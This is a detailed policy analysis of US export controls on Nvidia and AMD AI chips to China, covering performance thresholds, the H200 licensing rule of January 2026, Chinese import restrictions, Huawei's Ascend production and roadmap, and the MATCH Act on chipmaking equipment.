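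The size of the B300's advantage over the H200 depends on the kind of work. A company that trains a model with 16-bit numbers gets 2.3 times as much performance from a B300 as from an H200. Some companies can run a finished model at 4 bits without losing much quality, although a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which reduces accuracy somewhat. For them, the B300's advantage is even larger than the gap between the two chips' TPP figures. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and would have to do the work at 8 bits, where it performs about 1,980 tera-operations per second, a seventh of the B300's 14,000 at 4 bits.

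The gap in performance per dollar is smaller because the older chips are cheaper. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. At 16-bit precision, these ratios fall to about 3.3 and 1.7.

The figure of 3.54 for the 2022 rule compares the B300 with the H800, the best chip Nvidia actually made that met the 2022 limits. But if BIS had left the rule alone, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower interconnects, and there would have been no gap in TPP. The 2022 threshold would have become stricter over time only for interconnect bandwidth.

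### Whether a fixed threshold tightens by itself

CSIS describes the controls as designed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time rather than hamper its immediate progress. The limit of 4,800 fell further behind the most advanced chips without any action by BIS. The H100 reached 3.3 times the limit in 2022, and the B300 reached 11.7 times the limit in 2025, or 7.5 times when measured at 16 bits.

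A rival is limited by the best chip it can buy, which may be far below the export threshold. In the first year that chip was the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100. After the October 2023 rule it was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H800's TPP. The B300 now has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. The rule change accounts for a factor of 6.7, and progress from the H100 to the B300 accounts for a factor of 3.54, or only 2.3 at 16 bits. The rule change therefore widened the gap more than three years of improvement in Nvidia's chips did, but permission to sell the H200 undid the rule's contribution.

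The threshold tightened by itself after 2023, but only in the quantities that BIS measured. Nvidia limited the H20's arithmetic performance to what the rule allowed and put its effort into the chip's other capabilities. Since BIS no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, the H20 has the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but less than twice its memory bandwidth, at 7.7 terabytes per second.

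Memory bandwidth is especially important for running finished models, because a chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word. If the weights in use take up 50 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 80 times a second and an H100 at most 67 times, however fast either can calculate. An H20 can therefore answer a single user faster than an H100. Its slower arithmetic becomes a disadvantage when it serves many users together, because it reads the weights once for the whole group but must do the calculations for each user. Arithmetic speed also usually matters more in training, so the 2023 rule restricted China's ability to train models much more than its ability to use them.

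Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They expect restrictions to encourage both smuggling and domestic alternatives. Their main historical example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is not very close, because a skilled mechanic could emigrate and build a spinning machine, whereas a modern chip requires equipment that only a few companies make. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite a forecast that Huawei's production capacity would fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, which would widen the gap, at least for a few years.

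In 2024 BIS also began to restrict exports of HBM above a set bandwidth per square millimetre. CSIS says the limit covers HBM2E, an enhanced version of the second generation, and everything later. This made it harder for Huawei to obtain memory for its own processors. But the limit did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so the memory on an H20 remained unrestricted.

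## The H20, the H200 and a threshold that moves with the frontier

The 2023 limits stayed in force after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his administration increasingly decided chip by chip what Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, although that chip complied with the limits. It allowed them again in the summer, turned down the stronger B30A in November, and in December approved the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Officials defended the sales by pointing out that these chips were well behind Nvidia's best. The same reasoning underlies a rolling threshold, which rises as the frontier advances so that the rival gets better chips but never the best ones.

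### The H20 and the B30A

The April halt came without warning. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate about Nvidia's chips, found that commentators saw the halt as the clearest evidence that Washington can take back whatever it allows. When the administration relented, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was letting China have only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. But Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in its autumn quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

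Nvidia meanwhile lobbied to sell the B30A, essentially half of a B300. It would have had one die instead of two and four stacks of HBM instead of eight, and it would have cost about half as much. Trump said in August that he might agree to a chip from Blackwell, the B300's generation, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replied in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that such a reduction would hardly restrict the buyer. A company could match the performance of one B300 by buying two B30As for the same money. It estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. Trump decided against the sale, but a month later he approved sales of the H200, an older chip that offers less performance for the money.

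### The rule of January 2026

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff because the chips pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers some applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

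The B30A's TPP would have been about 28,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, which is half of the B300's and over the limit. At 8 or 16 bits, it would have been about 18,000, which is under the limit.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The buyer must not be military and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment.

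The most important condition is a limit on volume. The total TPP of a chip exported to China may be no more than half the total TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers since it went on sale. The limit applies to each chip separately, so American purchases of newer chips do not raise the allowance for the H200, which stops growing once Americans stop buying H200s. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance.

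Estimates of the allowance differ widely. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts it at about 890,000 chips, based on American sales of just under two million. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says up to one million, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary on an AI policy website, says as many as two million.

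Officials reportedly wanted to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", but BIS set a fixed TPP limit of 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. The B300's TPP was 2.7 times the new limit when the rule took effect. If the best chip's performance keeps doubling every 1.43 years, it will be about 5.5 times the limit 18 months later. BIS will therefore have to keep raising the limit if it wants a steady gap. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, suggested it might do so, saying in a press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

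### What reached China

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American officials were not the main obstacle. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

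Beijing was holding the chips back. In the summer it began to grant import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, about the number the Institute for Progress had calculated for the whole rule. Chinese officials reportedly planned to let in fewer than 200,000, for training only, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

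In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, that would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales or had recorded them under another heading.

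On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before, BIS had issued a new rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits. At list price, those orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the quarter's licensed sales.

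### Tying the threshold to the American frontier

If chips improve at a steady pace, keeping exports "18 months behind" keeps the speed ratio between the best chip and the exportable one constant for as long as the policy lasts. At the long-run doubling time of 1.43 years, the best chip is about 2.1 times as fast as the exportable one. At the slower pace of Nvidia's recent chips, it is about 1.5 times as fast.

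How far a chip lags also depends on which date officials count from. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024, 21 months before Trump approved it. But the H200 differs from the 2022 H100 only in its memory, so its processor design was already more than three years old when he did.

If the gap per chip is fixed, the leader's new compute divided by the rival's equals that gap multiplied by the number of chips the leader buys for each one the rival buys. The table shows this ratio for an 18-month delay at both speeds and for the H200, where the gap per chip is 3.5 because the B300's TPP is 3.5 times the H200's. The calculation excludes chips the rival makes for itself and is based on the leader buying only frontier chips.

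| Chips sold to the rival for every 100 the leader buys | 18 months behind, recent pace (gap of 1.5) | 18 months behind, long-run pace (gap of 2.1) | H200 against B300 (gap of 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | 21 | 35 |

The United States could let China buy about one 18-month-old chip for every five chips that American companies buy and still keep a ten-to-one advantage in total computing power. At the recent pace of improvement, the ratio would be closer to one for every seven. If there were a performance threshold but no limit on the number of chips sold, the size of the advantage would depend on Chinese demand.

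### Tying it to China's own best chip

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to basing the threshold on American chips. In a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed that American companies sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best chip China can make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the threshold each year from an intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The same threshold would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

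Under this proposal, the gap between American and exportable chips depends on how fast Huawei improves. If Huawei improves more slowly than Nvidia, as Huawei's own plans suggest, the gap widens. A threshold 18 months behind Nvidia would instead let China benefit from Nvidia's faster progress. The H200 would have been a borderline case, because its TPP is about 32% higher and its memory bandwidth 50% higher than those of Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip when Trump approved the sale.

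Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total compute, from both imported and domestic chips, to 10% of America's. In his letter, he warns of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and calls for an "ever-widening gap", but a 10% limit would keep the ratio constant at ten to one. BIS can refuse export licences as China approaches 10%, but that would not hold China to the limit if Chinese factories made enough chips to exceed it on their own.

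AI Frontiers recommends a similar but slightly looser approach. It would let American companies sell chips that match China's latest widely available ones, in numbers that keep America's total compute at around eight or nine times China's. It estimates that the ratio is now between 9:1 and 12:1. Lowering it from 10:1 to 8:1 would let China's compute grow by 25% relative to America's. That is a substantial amount of trade, but much less than the January rule could allow.

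Nobody knows the ratio accurately enough to apply either proposal reliably. An official would have to estimate China's existing stock of chips, its factories' output, smuggling and how long chips last. For 2025 alone, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The range of nine to twelve is wider than the change that AI Frontiers proposes. Epoch AI's data on where chips have ended up since 2022 imply a ratio of only about seven to one, at which neither proposal would permit any sales.

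AI Frontiers recognises the problem and criticises Moolenaar's annual assessment in particular, because a single mistake would affect a year of orders and the chips would stay in use long after anyone corrected it. It proposes that officials decide which mistake would be worse and choose the ratio accordingly. That is sensible, but the ratio would then largely reflect a judgement about risk, and Nvidia and its critics would keep arguing about it.

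### How much sales could change the ratio

The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed estimates of how sales would affect the lead. They cover only the compute that chipmakers produce in 2026, not the chips each country already has, so sales change these estimates more than they would change the ratio of total compute.

In its basic calculation for the B30A, the think tank assumed that American companies would design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and that Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. It assigned 75% of the American-designed chips to the United States and the rest to other countries. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the American advantage is 6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000, or about 31 to one. If smugglers take 4% of the American-designed chips to China, the advantage falls to between 11 and 12 to one.

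For its cautious export scenario, the think tank assumed that China would buy the same 26% share of Nvidia's planned output as it did before the 2022 controls. This reduces the American advantage to a factor of 4. In the most extreme scenario, in which other American companies also sell comparable chips, China ends up ahead by a factor of 1.1.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), also by the Institute for Progress, applies the method to Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip. The result depends on whether American companies can use the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips lack.

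| US advantage in compute produced in 2026 | If companies calculate at 8 bits | If American companies also use 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, lowest demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, highest demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The January rule limits the number of chips, so these figures don't forecast its effect. If China bought the 890,000 H200s that IAPS thinks the rule allows, it would gain the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, measured by TPP, and the American advantage in the basic calculation would fall from 31 to about 12. Nvidia's reported sales for the autumn quarter would lower it only to about 27. The 4% of chips that the think tank assumed smugglers would take is equivalent to about 276,000 B300s, more than the whole legal allowance.

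Chip quality matters less than these totals might suggest. For training at 8-bit precision, the Institute for Progress estimates that a cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. For many kinds of inference the two cost about the same, though Blackwell chips such as the B300 have up to a fivefold advantage on the work that suits them best. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation. For a country with enough money and electricity, access to many H200s would have been nearly as good as access to the most advanced chips.

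### The argument from dependence

Supporters of sales think this loss is worth accepting. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, put the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, money that an American company could spend on designing its next chips. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for them to switch to other chips. Nvidia's sales also take business from Huawei, which then earns less and gets less experience. Huang said in April that conceding the market would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

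The revenue argument is weakest when chips are scarce. Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, and Kress expects demand for newer chips to make up for lost Chinese business. H200s also use HBM and factory capacity that could go to Blackwell chips, so a sale to China may replace an American sale instead of adding to it. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

The Institute for Progress argues that imported chips would not displace Huawei's, for two reasons. Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so imports add to the total supply. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei, whatever exports the United States allows, by requiring state bodies and critical industries to buy Chinese chips.

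Events since then mostly support these replies. H200 prices have tripled, as one would expect if Chinese chips were failing to meet demand. Beijing plans to admit H200s for training but keep inference for Chinese processors. Companies could then import chips for the work at which Huawei is weakest while Huawei kept the rest of the market, so even large American sales would take little business from it.

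But the think tank overestimated how much Beijing wanted the chips. In October 2025 it predicted that China's restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips would be short-lived or would shrink, and in December it expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in significant volumes. Beijing instead limited H200 imports for most of 2026, despite the real harm to its own AI companies. Its reluctance suggests that Beijing, like supporters of the sales, took dependence on American chips seriously. The H20 ban had shown Chinese officials the risk of such dependence, and Moolenaar openly gave Chinese reliance on American hardware as an aim in his letter.

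Too few H200s reached China in 2026 to show whether large sales would have slowed Chinese chipmakers. Before October 2022, Nvidia sold China its best chips and Huawei had a small share of the market, but Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories in that period, so its weakness is poor evidence that Nvidia's sales held it back. There is better evidence that Chinese companies have remained dependent on Nvidia despite restrictions. The Institute for Progress notes that they still train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, partly because Huawei's software is less reliable.

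### Bills in Congress

The administration's policy changes led members of both parties to look for limits that the president could not trade away. At the hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip.

In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress dropped it from the final bill that December, but BIS included a milder version in the January rule, requiring exporters to certify that American orders would not suffer. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with large arms sales.

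A numerical limit in a statute would be harder for a president to loosen during trade talks, but also harder for anyone to update. Unless Congress included a formula or schedule for raising it, the limit would stay fixed and the gap would keep growing until Congress voted again. Requiring congressional review would avoid that problem, but each sale would then depend on the politics at the time.

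## Huawei's chip roadmap

Huawei's Ascend series is China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and American export limits will matter much less if Huawei catches up. US rules bar TSMC from making Ascend chips, so Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI's 2026 report *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* concludes that Huawei is unlikely to close the gap by 2030.

### Huawei's output in 2026

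Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Because Huawei is short of memory, the estimate starts from the number of chips that each source of memory could supply. The table multiplies those numbers by rounded figures for each chip's performance.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
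| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

These rows add up to 1.5 million chips and about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 880,000. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. The least certain input is the amount of smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI inferred from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

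More than 40% of Huawei's compute this year depends on foreign HBM. Another 40% or so comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's whole prompt at once. In this stage the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, so slow memory slows it down less. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

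### The gap between the best chips

In 4-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 can do 2,000 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion, or 6.75 times as many. The ratio rises to 17.5 in 2027, when Nvidia's main chip will be Rubin. The figures for 2028 depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips each company will mostly be making.

| Year | Huawei's chip | Trillion 4-bit operations per second | Nvidia's chip | Trillion 4-bit operations per second | Gap |
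|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | 2,000 | B300 | 13,500 | 6.75 |
| 2027 | Ascend 950 | 2,000 | Rubin | 35,000 | 17.5 |
| 2028 | Ascend 960 | 4,000 | Rubin Ultra | 38,000 | 9.5 |

On these numbers, the gap more than doubles and then shrinks by almost half. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation and has scheduled the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. That pace is faster than Nvidia's long-run rate of one doubling every 1.43 years. But Rubin Ultra could be twice as fast as Rubin, which would keep the gap near 18-fold. Nvidia also expects to start shipping its next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

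Epoch AI also describes the gap as a lag of three to four years that will last until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200's release.

In July 2025 the gap seemed to be narrowing instead. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025), also writing for Epoch AI, found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. They compared chips at 16 bits, which leaves out the B300's unusually fast 4-bit circuits. At 8 bits, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, so 4-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the newer figure.

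The rest of the increase, from 3 to 4.5, comes from Huawei's Ascend 950 being weaker than the 910C it follows. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire had already pointed out that Huawei's published plans included this decline. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which had unknowingly supplied Huawei through a shell company, so the catching up that Blablová and Rahman measured was partly due to Taiwanese manufacturing.

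Huawei has kept up better in memory bandwidth. The 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's rate. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

### Lithography and yield

A manufacturer can get more computing power into a chip by printing smaller transistors, making the die larger or putting more dies in one package. SMIC has trouble printing smaller transistors because export controls keep it from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a longer wavelength, which can't print lines as fine in one exposure. To print equally fine lines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time, raises costs and adds another chance of error.

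SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense until 2030, and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser than its current one. Huawei wants a fourfold improvement between its 950 and 970 chips, so most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from using more silicon.

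Using more silicon is expensive because a single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects occur at random with a density of D per square millimetre, the yield (the share of dies of area A that work) is

e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone die. If 70% of these dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The yield would be about 18% for each of the two 665-square-millimetre dies in a 910C and about 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. Huawei probably accepted a weaker chip to get more working ones from each wafer. Putting several small dies in one package can make up for the lost performance, but a fault in assembly wastes all of them, along with their memory.

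### Memory as the current bottleneck

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, counts 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. In trade talks the next year, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

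Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. For later years, Epoch therefore assumes that Huawei will have HBM only from Chinese makers, chiefly CXMT, and splits the resulting gap into two parts.

| Nvidia's advantage over a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
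| Compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2026 the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM, but Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with much more computing power, so Huawei's weaker chips will hold it back almost as much as scarce memory. Huawei would make just under 1 million H100 equivalents that year, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

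That figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast. It leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, which supply over 40% of this year's compute. Huawei's roadmap includes no more chips of this kind, but the company could add some if HBM stays scarce. Smuggled HBM could also raise Huawei's output, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese-made HBM, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

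Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030 is more favourable to China. Under the most optimistic assumptions about how much China's memory makers expand, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. But if Nvidia's output doubles each year after 2028, Huawei's share would be 3% to 4.5%, about the same as today, even though its output would have grown at least thirteenfold.

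### Larger clusters and folded chips

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them are communicating. Huawei's CloudMatrix does the same with 384 chips, but its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is too large to connect this way. Huawei instead arranges up to 8,192 chips in groups of 64, with fast links between neighbours and shared links, which may be congested, between distant groups. The system will perform well if programmers can keep most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how often they can do this.

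Huawei's unreliable programming software, CANN, makes this harder. Even Huawei's engineers could not finish training a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips. Larger clusters also do not increase the total number of chips. McGuire calculated that, even under generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks.

Huawei's plans for the years after 2030 rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two dies and bond them face to face, which fits up to twice as many transistors into the same area without shrinking them and shortens the distances signals travel. Huawei says its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and either uses 41% less power or runs 13% faster. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, two years after TSMC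 plans to introduce one.

The first folded Ascend is not due until 2030. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and heat is hard to remove from a stack. Yield is also a problem, because both dies have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. Nvidia will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6-nanometre process in its Feynman chips, two years before the first folded Ascend.

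LogicFolding could still change the forecast after 2030. Huawei hopes to add a third layer and then more, and to place memory directly on the processor so data can flow across the whole face of the die instead of only through its edges. Chinese companies are already strong in chip packaging and can legally buy most of the bonding machines. Chinese EUV machines would help even more, because folding multiplies whatever density a factory can print.

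### Why the forecasts differ

Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies for Huawei to produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. But they expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

It also depends on an optimistic view of SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and thought Ascend dies would need at most a third of them. McGuire suspected that SMIC had made few Ascend dies, if any. If Huawei produces about a million 950s this year, as Epoch AI estimates, SMIC will have made about 2 million good dies for them, and McGuire's suspicion will be out of date. But 5 million 910Cs would take nearly eight times as much good silicon, and SMIC has not yet shown it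 can make that much.

Patel and colleagues expected that, without smuggling, Ascend production would fall in 2026. Epoch AI thinks it nearly doubled, from 800,000 to 1.5 million. The main reason is the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei then found a part of inference where it was good enough.

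McGuire's forecast has held up well so far. He expected Huawei to make 1 to 2 million chips in 2026 and to produce between just under 3% and about 5% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates, 1.5 million and just under 4%, are near the middle of both ranges. McGuire also predicted a seventeenfold gap between the two companies' best chips by late 2027. Epoch AI arrives at almost the same number, but this is weak confirmation because both worked from the companies' published plans. McGuire predicted Beijing's behaviour less well. He thought it was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's chips as a negotiating tactic, but it later held back most of the H200s as well.

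### Controls on growth

A ban on chip sales limits how much compute a rival can add this year. Controls on equipment and memory affect how fast its own production can grow. Letting a rival import 100,000 chips gives it those chips once, while letting it import the machines for a factory that makes 100,000 chips a year gives it that many every year until the machines wear out. A mistake about equipment is therefore harder to correct. Lithography controls also slow the improvement of each chip.

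Equipment controls take longer to work. Machines already in China keep running, and a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip that developers can use to train models. Controls on HBM take an intermediate amount of time, because a buyer can stockpile HBM but can use each stack in only one chip. Samsung's last-minute shipments delayed the full effect of the 2024 controls by about two years.

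The equipment controls have also had gaps. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American restrictions six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies had time to order several years' worth of machines. CXMT could still buy leading Japanese tools for making the vertical connections through a stack of HBM. ASML could still sell China a DUV machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, the type SMIC uses for Ascend.

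### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to close these gaps. The version that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give allied countries 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies' exports, on the basis that their machines contain American technology. The controls would cover all DUV immersion machines, which SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, and the tools for vertical connections, which matter for both HBM and folding chips into three or more layers.

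The bill would also ban companies from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories and at any facility belonging to Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and certain others. Most equipment controls only slow the growth of production, but this ban could reduce China's existing production, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls both the servicing ban and matching controls by allied countries critical.

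Lawmakers have since weakened the bill. An amendment removed one class of etching tools and left DUV lithography as the only equipment under a country-wide ban, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Ruben Gallego still thought the bill too broad and suggested that it might have to wait until 2027. But the final text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December 2026, includes a version of it. McGuire, a former White House official, said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that this version was softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. On 9 December, Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

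The Dutch government objects that it should decide what Dutch companies export, and its trade minister planned to lobby against the act in Washington that week. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The United States can threaten ASML because the company's machines depend on American technology, but doing so gives ASML and its suppliers a reason to reduce that dependence.

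The April version would expire after five years. If the final law does too, it will lapse around the end of 2031, the year Huawei plans its largest jump in transistor density since it began folding chips.

### Whether controls accelerated Chinese investment

ASML also argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's development of chipmaking machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Huawei's spending is evidence that controls encourage investment. Patel and colleagues found that the company bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei's software, CANN, may also benefit. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips find faults in CANN that Huawei can then fix.

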